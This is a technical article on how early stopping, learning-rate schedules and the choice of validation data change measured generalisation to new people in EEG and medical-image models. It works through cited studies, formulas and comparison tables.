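# How early stopping, learning-rate schedules and other unreported training choices change measured generalisation to new people

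## What a score on new people measures, and which training choices affect it

Cross-subject evaluation measures how well a model works on held-out subjects, people whose data was not used to fit it. Researchers apply it to models trained on brain signals, muscle signals, movement or medical recordings, because these models usually have to work on new people, such as a clinic's next patient. The score depends on the network, the recordings and the training recipe, which is every other setting of the training run: the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the length of the run, the rule that ends it and the random seed.

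Suppose two groups train the same published network on the same recordings, test it on the same held-out people, and report very different accuracies. One group trained for a fixed time while steadily lowering the learning rate. The other kept the rate constant and ended training when a monitored score stopped improving. Both followed the published description, which didn't specify a learning-rate schedule or when to stop training.

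In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) kept the same stopping rule but changed whose data it monitored. They trained EEGNet, a small and widely used network, on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages at the scalp, to classify 88 people as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. When the rule monitored the person being tested, the median accuracy was 94.42%. When it monitored someone else, the median fell by 36.51% of that value, to about 60%. The models behind the lower figure had one fewer person to train on, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. On a different task, recognising real and imagined fist movements, the same change lowered EEGNet's accuracy by only 3.34%, so the effect varies greatly with the task.

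### How a training run produces a model

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and corrects them in small steps. The program takes a batch of examples, say 64 four-second windows of EEG, computes the network's predictions and measures their error with a loss function. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and steepness in which the loss would rise, and moves every weight a little the other way. That is one update. In its simplest form:

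w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · g(t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights after t updates, g(t) for the gradient on the current batch, and η(t) for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight, but η still scales every step. If η is too large, the weights keep overshooting good values, and if it is too small, training ends before they reach them. A learning-rate schedule is a rule for changing η during training.

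One pass through the training data is an epoch. EEG researchers also use the word for a short slice of a recording, but "window" is clearer. The Alzheimer's task above had 17,252 windows, so training took roughly 265 updates per epoch, or about 26,500 if it reached the cap of 100 epochs.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, usually at the end of an epoch, so a run of 100 epochs can produce 100 candidate models. These models share an architecture, a training set and initial weights, but they can score quite differently on the same new person. Early stopping automates the choice of which model to report by ending the run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, according to the score on monitored data.

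### Training, validation and test people

A sound evaluation assigns people to three separate roles. Training people supply the windows from which the program computes gradients. Validation people don't contribute to the gradients, but their scores guide decisions such as the learning rate and the stopping point. Test people supply the reported score and should not influence any earlier step. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) classify data used for early stopping as development data and reserve the word "test" for data with no role in development.

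Published papers use the term "validation set" more loosely. In the ordinary, non-nested schemes that Del Pup and colleagues compared, the validation set is used both to decide when to stop training and to calculate the final score. In other papers, it contains only windows from the training people. A reader therefore has to check how a set was used in the experiment, whatever it is called.

Most datasets of this kind are small, so if people were divided into three groups only once, the result would depend on who was in each group. Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) evaluation avoids this by testing on each person in turn, after training on all the others. With n people, it takes n training runs and gives n scores. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 216 papers and found that LOSO was the most common way of testing on new people. The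 survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) lists two alternatives: group k-fold cross-validation, which holds out several people at a time, and a fixed set of held-out people.

The headline figure from LOSO is usually the mean of the individual scores:

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where aᵢ is the accuracy on person i of a model trained without that person. No single model has accuracy A, since every term comes from a different one. A describes a procedure: this architecture, fitted by this recipe to about n − 1 people, then applied to one more person from a similar population. The recipe enters all n terms. A change of stopping rule can therefore move the whole average, even though every paper involved would describe its method by the same network's name.

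Leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) cross-validation specifies the test person but not whose data to use for validation, so researchers often use the test person's data for that too. Nested cross-validation prevents this by using only the remaining people's data to make every choice.

### Why the person is the unit

Skull shape, electrode placement, habits of movement and many other factors make windows of body signals from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. A model therefore tends to get a held-out subject's windows right or wrong together. Del Pup and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in their disease tasks, where some held-out subjects scored close to 0%. Independent guesses on a couple of hundred windows would almost never all be wrong, so the models had put the whole person in the wrong class.

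A test on thousands of windows from 20 people therefore has 20 independent cases. Baygin and colleagues likewise state that 600 windows from 30 people remain 30 independent cases for any claim about new people.

The uncertainty in a mean score can depend heavily on whether people or trials are treated as independent. *ThinkNet* (Basit, Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested a compact network on BCI Competition IV-2a, a public dataset in which nine people each completed 288 trials of imagining one of four kinds of movement. Mean accuracy was 44.35%, with a standard deviation of 15.70 points between people. If people are treated as independent, the standard error is 15.70/√9, or 5.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the mean. If all 2,592 trials are treated as independent, the standard error falls to √(0.4435 × 0.5565 / 2592), or 1.0 point, and the interval to about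 2 points either side.

The narrow interval shows only how much the score would change with fresh trials from the same nine people, which few readers need to know. Comparing two methods person by person can narrow the wide interval, because the same people tend to be hard for both methods. Even then, the interval is approximate, because any two LOSO models share nearly all their training people and the nine scores are therefore not fully independent. Basit and colleagues call their own intervals descriptive for this reason.

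Extra training runs do not increase the number of participants. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained 300 models on recordings from 15 participants. They averaged the results within each participant before computing any interval, which left 15 values, one per participant. Basit and colleagues did the same with their three seeds per person.

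### A faulty split and test-set tuning

Two different faults can inflate a score on supposedly new people, and writers often call both of them "data leakage".

A faulty split puts windows from the same person in both the training and test sets. The network can then predict the label from features that identify the person. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease and measured 99.8% accuracy with this kind of split, but 53.0%, indistinguishable from chance, on unseen people. Assigning all of a person's windows to the same set prevents this problem. Averaging over many faulty splits makes the score steadier, but it still does not measure accuracy on new people.

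Test-set tuning means choosing a setting or checkpoint by its score on the same data that give the reported result. It can happen even when the split is correct. In the 94.42% result above, no window from the test person was used to compute a gradient, so a check that training and test people are disjoint would have passed. But the test person's labels were used to choose which of up to 100 checkpoints supplied the score.

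Using test scores to choose the number of training epochs is common. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LibEER*, rebuilt seventeen published networks for recognising emotions from EEG. They report that many studies in the field give the best test score over all epochs, and that none of the original set-ups they reproduced divided the data into training, validation and test sets. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) reports the same fault in systems that suggest products or films, where code shared by some researchers used the test data to choose the number of epochs.

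Looking at test scores during training is harmless as long as no decision depends on them. Brookshire and colleagues plotted test accuracy after every epoch, but they trained every model for exactly 70 epochs and took the architectures from earlier papers without tuning, so the curves could not affect the result. When judging a paper, it therefore helps to check two things: whether any test person's windows were used to compute gradients, which would make the split unsound, and whether any test person's scores were used to make a choice, which would be test-set tuning.

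### The choices that papers often leave out

Authors often leave even the data split unclear. Kukhilava and colleagues could not determine it for 19.1% of the experiments they reviewed. Training details are often unclear too. Liu and colleagues followed the original papers as closely as they could, but their rebuilt networks scored 3.85 points lower on average, which they attributed mainly to missing details about the models and set-ups. One network, DAN, scored 76.29% when tested on one held-out person at a time, compared with the published 83.81%. The average gap probably understates the problem across the field, because Liu and colleagues kept only networks whose rebuilt score came within 10% of the original.

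Published accuracies for EEGNet vary widely. On nine people and four classes of imagined movement, where guessing gives 25%, Basit and colleagues obtained 40.29% on held-out subjects. *Meta-cognitive Multi-scale Hierarchical Reasoning for Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) reports 52.7%, and *Bidirectional Time-Frequency Pyramid Network for Enhanced Robust EEG Classification* (2025) reports 59.64%. The results come from separate pipelines, so nobody can tell how much of the 19-point spread is due to training and how much to other differences, such as preprocessing.

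*ERP-XTTN* (2026), which describes a network that classifies the brain's responses to single events, shows that full reporting is possible by giving nearly the whole training recipe in two paragraphs. The table lists the choices that papers most often omit, with values from papers that state them.

| Choice | What it does | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored data | Supplies the score that ends the run or picks the checkpoint | 15% of the training people's trials (*ERP-XTTN*); one whole person, in the architecture search of Basit and colleagues |
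| Monitored metric | Defines what counts as an improvement | Loss (Del Pup and colleagues); accuracy (Kukhilava and colleagues); F1 score (Liu and colleagues) |
| Patience | Sets how many epochs without improvement the run may continue | 15 (Del Pup and colleagues); 50–75 (Basit and colleagues) |
| Maximum epochs | Caps the length of the run | 100 (Del Pup and colleagues); 250 (*ERP-XTTN*); 500–750 (Basit and colleagues) |
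| Best or last checkpoint | Decides which saved weights face the test person | Best (Del Pup and colleagues); last (Brookshire and colleagues); a new model trained for the chosen number of epochs (*ERP-XTTN*) |
| Peak learning rate | Sets the largest step size | 0.001 (*ERP-XTTN*); 0.00001 to 0.001, depending on network and task (Del Pup and colleagues) |
| Schedule and its length | Sets how fast the steps shrink, and by when | None (Basit and colleagues); multiplication by 0.995 (Del Pup and colleagues); 5 epochs rising, then 100 falling (*ERP-XTTN*) |
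| Seeds | Fix the random parts of a run, such as initial weights and data order | One (Liu and colleagues); three (Basit and colleagues) |

Readers can't tell how far a schedule lowers the learning rate from its name alone. Multiplying the rate by 0.995 once per epoch leaves 61% of it after 100 epochs, while the cosine schedule in *ERP-XTTN* lowers the rate to 1% of its peak over a similar span. Early stopping also affects how much of the schedule a run completes. If it ends a run at epoch 40 under that cosine schedule, the rate is still at about 73% of its peak, and the run never takes the small late steps that the schedule was meant to provide. Someone who copies the schedule but uses a longer patience may train a noticeably different model.

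How each value was chosen matters as much as the value itself, but is reported less often. Del Pup and colleagues explain that they compared 13 candidate learning rates by accuracy on the validation people, separately for each network and task. Kukhilava and colleagues describe their training settings in detail, including label smoothing of 0.01, which slightly softens the target labels. They adopted it because it raised accuracy by about 1% for some models, but they do not say whose data showed the gain. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the gain was measured on the validation data, which would be legitimate, or on the held-out subjects, which would be a small case of test-set tuning.

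## Choosing when training stops

The longer a network trains, the more closely it usually fits the people in its training data. Its accuracy on new people often rises at first and then levels off or falls, so the stopping point can change the reported score.

### Why stopping early acts as regularisation

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could. Linear regression shows why early stopping does this, because a simple formula describes the whole course of its training.

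Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and gradient descent reduces the squared error, starting from weights of zero. Principal component analysis splits the inputs into uncorrelated directions, each a fixed combination of features. The eigenvalue λ of a direction is the variance of the training inputs along it. If ŵ is the weight that fits the training data best in that direction, the gradient there is λ(w − ŵ), so each update with learning rate η multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηλ. After k small updates,

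w = ŵ · [1 − (1 − ηλ)^k] ≈ ŵ · [1 − exp(−λt)], where t = ηk

Training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and 1 − exp(−λt) is the fraction of the direction that the model has learned.

At t = 3, the model has learned 95% of a strong direction with λ = 1 but only 14% of a weak one with λ = 0.05. It doesn't reach 95% of the weak direction until t = 60. With a learning rate of 0.01, those times correspond to 300 and 6,000 updates. A run that ends after 300 updates therefore produces a model that makes little use of the weak direction, even though nobody specified that it should.

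Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect to early stopping. It learns the fraction λ/(λ + p) of each direction, where p is the size of the penalty. With p = 1/t and t = 3, the fractions are 0.75 and 0.13. These only approximately match the fractions from early stopping, but both methods shrink the weak directions most.

Whether this helps new people depends on what the weak directions contain. Imagine one direction that predicts the label in everyone and another that predicts it only among the training people, because it reflects who they are. Let both have a best-fit weight of 1, and let both matter equally for a new person. The new person's squared error then combines the part of the shared direction that the model still lacks with the part of the personal direction that it has already learned:

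E(t) = exp(−2λₛt) + (1 − exp(−λₚt))²

where λₛ and λₚ are the eigenvalues of the shared and the personal direction. If the shared direction is the strong one (λₛ = 1, λₚ = 0.05), the error starts at 1, falls to 0.02 near t = 2.6 and climbs back to 0.90 by t = 60. A good stopping rule is worth a great deal here.

Swapping the two eigenvalues raises the error to 1.6 at t = 3, and the error never falls below 0.99. The model then learns the personal signature before the shared pattern, so no stopping rule can separate the two. This can easily happen with body signals because they differ so much between people. The remedy then has to be something other than early stopping, such as training on more people or changing the preprocessing.

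### When stopping early helps at all

Deep networks also change their features during training, so the formula describes them only loosely. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, examined a related problem in which some training labels are random and a model can fit them only by memorising them. They found that whether early stopping is essential in this setting depends on the model.

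Their theory covers kernel methods, which predict from a new input's similarity to each training input. The similarity function has a linear part, which learns the rule shared by all examples, and a remainder, which lets the model adjust its output at one training example while hardly changing it elsewhere. The ratio of the remainder to the linear part decides among three cases:

- If the ratio is small, the model can fit the random labels only by distorting the shared rule. Test error reaches its lowest point partway through training and then rises, so early stopping is necessary.
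- If the ratio is large, test error falls until the end of training, but a different similarity function would have given a lower one.
- At the boundary between these cases, training to the end gives the lowest error of any similarity function in the family at any stopping time.

This is because, under the formulas, a fully trained model learns the shared rule exactly as ridge regression would, with a penalty equal to that ratio. Early stopping adds more regularisation, which helps when this built-in penalty is too small and hurts when it is already too large.

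Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained networks on photographs of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, all correctly labelled, and 1,400 cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In smaller or shallower networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the networks memorised the cars' labels. In larger, deeper convolutional networks, the error was lowest after the networks had memorised every car's label, so stopping early brought no visible benefit.

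That result is a reason to check whether a stopping rule is needed, but it does not show that networks for body signals can do without one. The large networks had from about one to about 100 adjustable weights per training image. EEGNet has far fewer per training example. The three-channel version that *ERP-XTTN* tested has 2,017 weights, and on one dataset of brain responses to one's own errors, it learns from roughly 15,600 trials, or about 0.13 weights per trial.

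The noise is different too. A random label affects a single photograph, whereas a personal signature recurs in hundreds of windows and can correlate with the label across all of them, so a network can hardly store it as a set of isolated exceptions. The new cat and dog photographs also came from the same collection as the training photographs, while a held-out subject differs from the training people in many ways.

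### Monitoring loss or accuracy

Most stopping rules monitor either the loss or a score such as accuracy. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label, so it changes a little with almost every update. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. With 300 validation trials, accuracy changes in steps of a third of a percentage point, so several checkpoints may tie.

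Accuracy is also a poor way to choose checkpoints when the validation task is too easy. In *CORTIVA*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained models to identify, from a person's brain recordings, which of 200 images that person had been viewing. During validation they scored the recordings for ten images of the same concept separately and then averaged the scores. This made the task so easy that accuracy was close to its ceiling and barely differed between checkpoints, so they chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

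One reason to monitor accuracy is that papers often report it, and loss can worsen while accuracy improves. Suppose a model is validated on 100 trials of a two-class task. At an early checkpoint, it gets 70 trials right, giving the correct label a probability of 0.7, and 30 wrong, giving the correct label 0.4. The mean negative log of these probabilities, which is the loss, is 0.52. At a later checkpoint, it gets 74 right, with a probability of 0.97 for the correct label, and 26 wrong, with a probability of 0.05. Accuracy has risen by four points, but the loss has risen to 0.80 because the model now gives the correct label a much lower probability when it is wrong. A rule that monitors loss would keep the early checkpoint, while one that monitors accuracy would keep the later one.

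The better choice depends on how people will use the model. The later model's overconfidence matters if a clinician will read its probabilities, but not if only the predicted class counts. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a compromise. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it changes in smaller steps than accuracy and does not depend on a threshold. However, it needs enough examples of both classes, as the breast-lesion comparison below shows.

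### Patience and the choice of checkpoint

Validation scores fluctuate from epoch to epoch. With a patience of two or three epochs, a run can end during a brief dip, well before the model has finished improving. A longer patience makes this less likely and mainly adds computing time, provided that the rule restores the best checkpoint.

Patience values from different papers are hard to compare because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the dataset and batch size. Wang and Chen used a patience of 5 epochs. With 14,540 training inputs in batches of 384, each epoch had about 38 updates, so their patience was about 190 updates. *ERP-XTTN* reports a patience of 15 epochs. On its error-response dataset, an epoch takes roughly 104 updates in batches of 128, so its patience is about 1,560 updates. That is three times Wang and Chen's patience in epochs, but about eight times in updates.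 Someone who moves a patience value to a much smaller or larger dataset should convert it to updates first.

Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score protects against later training that makes the model worse. But that score is the highest of many noisy ones, so it is partly due to luck and too high to report as an estimate of accuracy on new people.

Keeping the last checkpoint avoids this element of luck, but if early stopping ended the run, that checkpoint comes a full patience period after the best one. Keeping it makes most sense when the run has a planned length and the learning rate is close to zero by the end, because the last few checkpoints are then nearly identical.

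### Fixed lengths and retraining on all the data

Researchers can also fix the same number of epochs for every fold in advance, as Brookshire and colleagues did with 70. Nobody then has to be held out of training for validation, and a reader can repeat the procedure exactly. In a dataset of nine people, training on one more person can matter more than finding the ideal epoch.

Researchers who train for a fixed number of epochs still have to choose that number. A number taken from an earlier paper may suit that paper's network and dataset but not the new ones. Training every network for the same number of epochs can also distort a comparison between them, since one may need 20 epochs and another 200.

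Two-phase schemes use validation data to decide how long to train, then put those data back into training. Schirrmeister and colleagues used one in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017). They first trained on part of the training data until validation accuracy stopped improving. Then they returned to the best checkpoint and continued on the training and validation data together until the validation loss fell to the level the training loss had reached in the first phase.

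The more recent procedure in *ERP-XTTN* starts again from scratch. For each held-out subject, it has these steps:

1. Set aside 15% of the training people's trials, keeping the same proportions of each person and each class.
2. Train on the other 85%, with a patience of 15 epochs, and note the epoch with the highest AUC on the trials set aside.
3. Discard that model and train a new one on all the trials for the same number of epochs.
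4. Test the new model on the held-out subject.

The final model thus learns from every available trial, but this requires a second training run. If that run uses the same number of epochs, it includes about 18% more updates because all the trials are back in use. At the same learning rate, training time t in the formula above also grows by 18%. Matching the number of updates instead would give the model fewer passes over each trial. Neither choice is clearly right, so a paper should state which one was used.

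Retraining also leaves no validation data to check the final model. If the second run goes badly by chance, the first sign is a poor test score, and repeating the run for that reason would be tuning on the test set. Training with several seeds and averaging all the scores, as *ERP-XTTN* does with five, reduces the effect of one bad run without such tuning.

### Whose data the rule monitors

When the validation trials come from the people in the training set, a model can raise its validation score by learning about those people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading this can be in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, where they attached EEG electrodes to ten watermelons. A watermelon has no brain activity, but its recordings still drift slowly, so moments close in time resemble each other. EEG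 from people has the same property, called temporal autocorrelation.

Xu and colleagues cut the recordings into blocks and labelled each block following the layout of three well-known EEG experiments. They did the same with recordings from ten people listening to speech, which had nothing to do with the new labels. No model could genuinely predict these labels in a new subject. The team then trained a simple network, tested it on unseen subjects and compared two kinds of validation data. The table gives accuracies in percent.

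| Recordings and task | Chance | Same-subject validation | Test after it | Unseen-subject validation | Test after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelons, 40 image classes | 2.5 | 80.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Watermelons, 4 emotions | 25 | 86.1 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.9 |
| Watermelons, 2 directions of attention | 50 | 99.4 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| People, 40 image classes | 2.5 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
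| People, 4 emotions | 25 | 74.6 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| People, 2 directions of attention | 50 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With same-subject validation, validation accuracy ranged from 69% to 100%, but test accuracy stayed at chance. Windows from the same block were in both the training and validation sets, so the network could recognise the block and recall its label. A stopping rule based on this validation accuracy would tend to select the epoch at which the network had best memorised the blocks. With unseen-subject validation, validation accuracy stayed near chance, correctly indicating poor test performance.

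Real experiments are usually less extreme because they contain a pattern that people share, and a validation score from the training subjects can track how well the network learns it for a while. The risk also depends on how the experimenters arranged the labels. Several tasks in *ERP-XTTN* mix the two classes within a session, for example by playing rare tones among frequent ones. Slow drift is then of little use for predicting the label, so monitoring trials from the training subjects is easier to defend. The network can still learn how those particular people respond, which will raise the validation score even if it doesn't help with new people.

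*ERP-XTTN* used unseen validation subjects for only one of its networks, EPMN, which compares each trial with typical examples of each class. EPMN had the lowest average AUC of the five methods (0.697, against 0.732 for EEGNet), and its average varied more between seeds. The stopping rule may have contributed to both differences, but EPMN was also trained differently in other ways, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

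Monitoring unseen subjects to decide when to stop matches the purpose of the evaluation, but those subjects can't be used for training, and a score from only a few people is noisy. In the two-direction task on watermelons, validation accuracy reached 56.1%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, although the recordings contained no information about direction.

A single validation subject is an especially unreliable basis for choosing when to stop, because that person's accuracy may peak at an unusual epoch. Whether the person is easy or hard to classify matters little, since the rule compares that person's accuracy at different epochs. If individual best epochs had a standard deviation of 15 epochs around the typical value, a rule based on one person would typically miss that value by about 15 epochs. Taking the mean of four people's best epochs would halve the error.

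Rotating the validation role lets the final model train on everyone except the test person. With nine people and one held out for testing, researchers can train eight times, monitoring a different one of the remaining eight people each time. They then do a final run on all eight, using the median of the eight selected epochs as its length. None of these runs uses the test person to decide when to stop. The procedure takes nine runs per test person and 81 in total, compared with nine in total for a fixed training length, but 81 runs are practical for a small network such as EEGNet.

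### Four stopping recipes compared on breast-tissue slides

Few papers compare stopping rules while holding everything else fixed. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, did so before their main analysis. They used 547 microscope slides from 189 patients, with each slide labelled as one of seven types of breast tissue, from normal to invasive cancer. A large pretrained network turned the images into features, and a smaller network learned to classify the slides from those features. All of a patient's slides went into the same set (training, validation or test), so the validation and test scores both came from people who were not in the training set.

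The study compared four recipes: stopping on validation loss, stopping on the validation AUC for atypical lesions, and training for a fixed 20 or 40 epochs. Atypical lesions lie between benign tissue and cancer and are the hardest to classify. The study measured error with the ranked probability score, which is lower when the model puts more probability on the correct type or on types close to it in severity.

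The rule, fixed in advance, was to choose the recipe with the lowest validation error unless a simpler recipe came within 0.005 of it. Test scores played no part in the choice. Five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times, gave 15 models per recipe. The last column shows the results of applying the models to 118 slides from another hospital.

| Recipe | Selected epoch, median (range) | Validation error | Test error | Test AUC, atypical | Outside-hospital AUC, atypical |
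|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on validation loss | 2 (0–5) | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Stop on validation AUC | 9 (0–25) | 0.087 | 0.099 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Fixed, 20 epochs | 19 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Fixed, 40 epochs | 39 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The epoch count starts at zero, so a median of 2 means three passes through the training data. Stopping on validation loss gave the lowest validation error, by 0.013, well over the margin of 0.005. Part of that lead arose because the two early-stopping recipes chose their checkpoints on the same validation slides used to measure their error, which made them look better than they were. Test error exceeded validation error by 0.016 for the recipe that stopped on loss and by 0.012 for the one that stopped on AUC, but by only 0.005 and 0.004 for the two recipes with fixed training lengths. The recipes still ranked in the same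 order on the test slides.

Hernandez and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for this comparison, but the intervals for other changes to the same kind of model in their study are a rough guide. Those 95% intervals for the change in error extended about 0.01 to 0.02 either side of the estimate. By that standard, the gap of 0.029 between stopping on loss and training for 40 epochs is probably real. The gap of 0.018 to the 20-epoch recipe is borderline, and the gap of 0.009 to stopping on AUC could easily be chance. The differences in test AUC are at most 0.03, while comparable intervals extend about 0.06 either side, so these differences are too small to distinguish the recipes.

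Stopping on loss leads more clearly on outside-hospital AUC, by 0.04 to 0.06, but only 15 of those 118 slides were atypical. With so few positive cases, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.075 for a single AUC. The error of a difference between two models is smaller, because both classify the same slides, but a lead of 0.06 is still not firm evidence. The comparison supports the conclusion that 40 epochs were too many for this model, but the other three recipes may differ less than the table suggests.

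Another comparison in the study shows that the choice of monitored metric can change a reported score without improving the model much. On the dataset's official split into training, validation and test slides, Hernandez and colleagues monitored the F1 score instead of validation loss. F1 combines the share of atypical slides that the model finds with the share of its atypical calls that are correct. The test F1 for atypical lesions rose by 0.15 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23), but AUC changed by only 0.03 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.08).

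The new rule had mainly favoured checkpoints that called more slides atypical, raising the atypical share by 10 percentage points. Under cross-validation, the same change had no visible effect on F1. A reader who saw only the F1 gain on the official split might have credited it to a better model.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the recipe that stopped on AUC to repeat one set of experiments, which tested how adding or removing lesions on a slide changes the model's output. All seven hypotheses in that set had the same outcome under both recipes. Repeating experiments with just one alternative recipe is a practical way to show that a conclusion does not depend on the stopping rule.

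### Signs that a stopping rule works badly

Listing the selected epoch for each fold and seed reveals most problems with a stopping rule. This takes no extra work, because the training program already has the numbers.

If many selected epochs are at or near the maximum, the cap ended those runs while the models were still improving. Wang and Chen tested for this by extending otherwise identical runs from 18 to 60 epochs. Validation loss fell by a further 7.1% on average, so they used the longer limit. Their main test uses new images seen by the same person, and training that helps there might not help with new people. The check works the same way when the validation subjects are unseen. A researcher raises the cap until hardly any of the selected epochs are close to it.

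Selected epochs can also cluster near the start of training. In the breast-lesion study, stopping on loss selected epochs 0 to 5, so the best model sometimes came after a single pass through the data. Validating once per epoch is then too coarse, because the best point may lie between two checkpoints. Validating several times per epoch would locate it better, and a lower learning rate would spread the same learning over more epochs.

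If the selected epoch varies widely between folds, that suggests the choice depends largely on noise. In the breast-lesion study, stopping on AUC gave epochs from 0 to 25. Each validation set would have contained only about ten of the dataset's 89 atypical slides, so a change in the ranking of one or two slides could determine the epoch. Validating on more people, using a smoother metric or using a single median epoch for all folds would make the rule more stable. Some variation is harmless, because if the validation curve is nearly flat between epochs 10 and 40, for example, any epoch in that range gives much the same model.

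Loss and accuracy may select very different checkpoints. In the breast-lesion study, the median selected checkpoint was 2 for loss and 9 for AUC, which is consistent with a model that keeps ranking cases well while its probabilities become overconfident. A researcher who finds such a gap can evaluate both checkpoints on validation people and commit to the metric that suits the intended use before opening the test data. The choice hardly matters if the two checkpoints perform almost equally on new people, but otherwise the paper should report both results.

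## Choosing the learning rate, its schedule and the length of training

The best epoch to stop at depends on the learning rate up to that point. A network that reaches its best checkpoint at epoch 5 with a high learning rate may need about 50 epochs at a tenth of that rate. Researchers therefore have to choose the learning rate, its schedule and the length of training together, and a paper that reports only one or two of them does not fully specify the training.

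### Five common schedules

In these formulas, e is the number of epochs completed, T is the planned length of training in epochs and η₀ is the highest learning rate in the schedule. Many programs change the rate after every update, in which case e and T count updates instead of epochs.

- **Constant:** η(e) = η₀.
- **Exponential:** η(e) = η₀ · γ^e, where γ is slightly below 1.
- **Cosine:** η(e) = η_min + ½(η₀ − η_min)(1 + cos(πe/T)). The final rate, η_min, is often zero.
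- **One-cycle:** the rate rises for R epochs and then falls almost to zero. In a common version it starts at η₀/25 and follows η₀ · [0.04 + 0.48(1 − cos(πe/R))] up to epoch R, then ½η₀(1 + cos(π(e − R)/(T − R))).
- **Reduce-on-plateau:** η(e) = η₀ · f^m, where m counts how often the monitored score has gone a set number of epochs without improving. The factor f is often 0.1.

Many recipes also start with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to η₀ over the first few epochs. The first gradients can be large and erratic, especially when an existing network has a new output layer, and small first steps limit the damage to the network's weights.

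The table shows the learning rate as a percentage of its peak for training planned to last 100 epochs. The last two columns add up the rates epoch by epoch, with the peak counted as 1.

| Schedule | Epoch 20 | Epoch 50 | Epoch 80 | Epoch 100 | Sum to epoch 20 | Sum to epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.995 | 90 | 78 | 67 | 61 | 19 | 79 |
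| Cosine, η_min = 0 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 50 |
| One-cycle, R = 30 | 76 | 81 | 19 | 0 | 6 | 51 |
| Reduce-on-plateau, tenfold cuts at epochs 45 and 70 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 48 |

In the previous section's linear model, training time t was the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. When the rate varies, t is the sum of the rates over all updates. A full cosine run therefore has half the training time of a constant-rate run with the same peak rate and number of epochs.

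### What large early steps and small late steps do

The same linear model, with noise added, shows what step size does. Each gradient comes from one batch, so it differs at random from the gradient over all the data. Let σ be the standard deviation of that difference. An update multiplies the gap between the weight and its best-fit value by 1 − ηλ, but it also adds noise of size ησ. After many updates, the two effects balance and the weight wobbles around the best fit with variance

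V = ησ² / [λ(2 − ηλ)] ≈ ησ² / (2λ)

With λ = 1 and σ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 closes 95% of the initial gap in 29 updates, but the weight then keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.23. A rate of 0.01 closes the same 95% in about 300 updates, and the standard deviation is then only 0.07. A falling schedule gets some of both benefits, since the large early steps close the gap quickly and the small late ones average out the noise.

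The late steps add little to t. In the cosine schedule above, the last 20 epochs contribute about 1% of the total. In real networks, however, the training loss often drops sharply when the learning rate falls, and the network may then begin to fit details of the people in the training set that the noise had kept it from learning.

Large steps also affect which solution a network finds. In the linear model, the weight diverges if ηλ exceeds 2. Similarly, plain gradient descent with a large η cannot settle in the steepest regions of a network's loss surface, so it tends to end up somewhere flatter. Flat solutions often do better on new data from the same source, but it is much less clear that they do better on new people.

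### Why the schedule and the stopping rule have to fit each other

Early stopping can end a run before the schedule has reduced the learning rate much. If it selects the model from epoch 20 of a cosine schedule planned for 100 epochs, the rate is still at 90% of its peak. A cosine schedule planned for 20 epochs would have reached zero by then, and its learning rates summed over those epochs would be about half as large. A paper could accurately describe either run as "a cosine schedule, 20 epochs".

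The description "cosine schedule with early stopping" therefore does not fully specify how a model was trained, even within one study. *NeuralBench* (2026), a benchmark of brain-signal models, specifies a warm-up over the first 10% of training, then a cosine schedule, for up to 50 epochs with a patience of 10. Suppose one model's validation score peaks at epoch 10 and another's at epoch 40. The first model's checkpoint is saved when the learning rate is 97% of its peak, and its run stops at epoch 20, when the rate is still 75% of its peak. The second model's checkpoint is saved when the rate is down to 12%. Only the second model has trained at a low rate, although both have the same stated settings.

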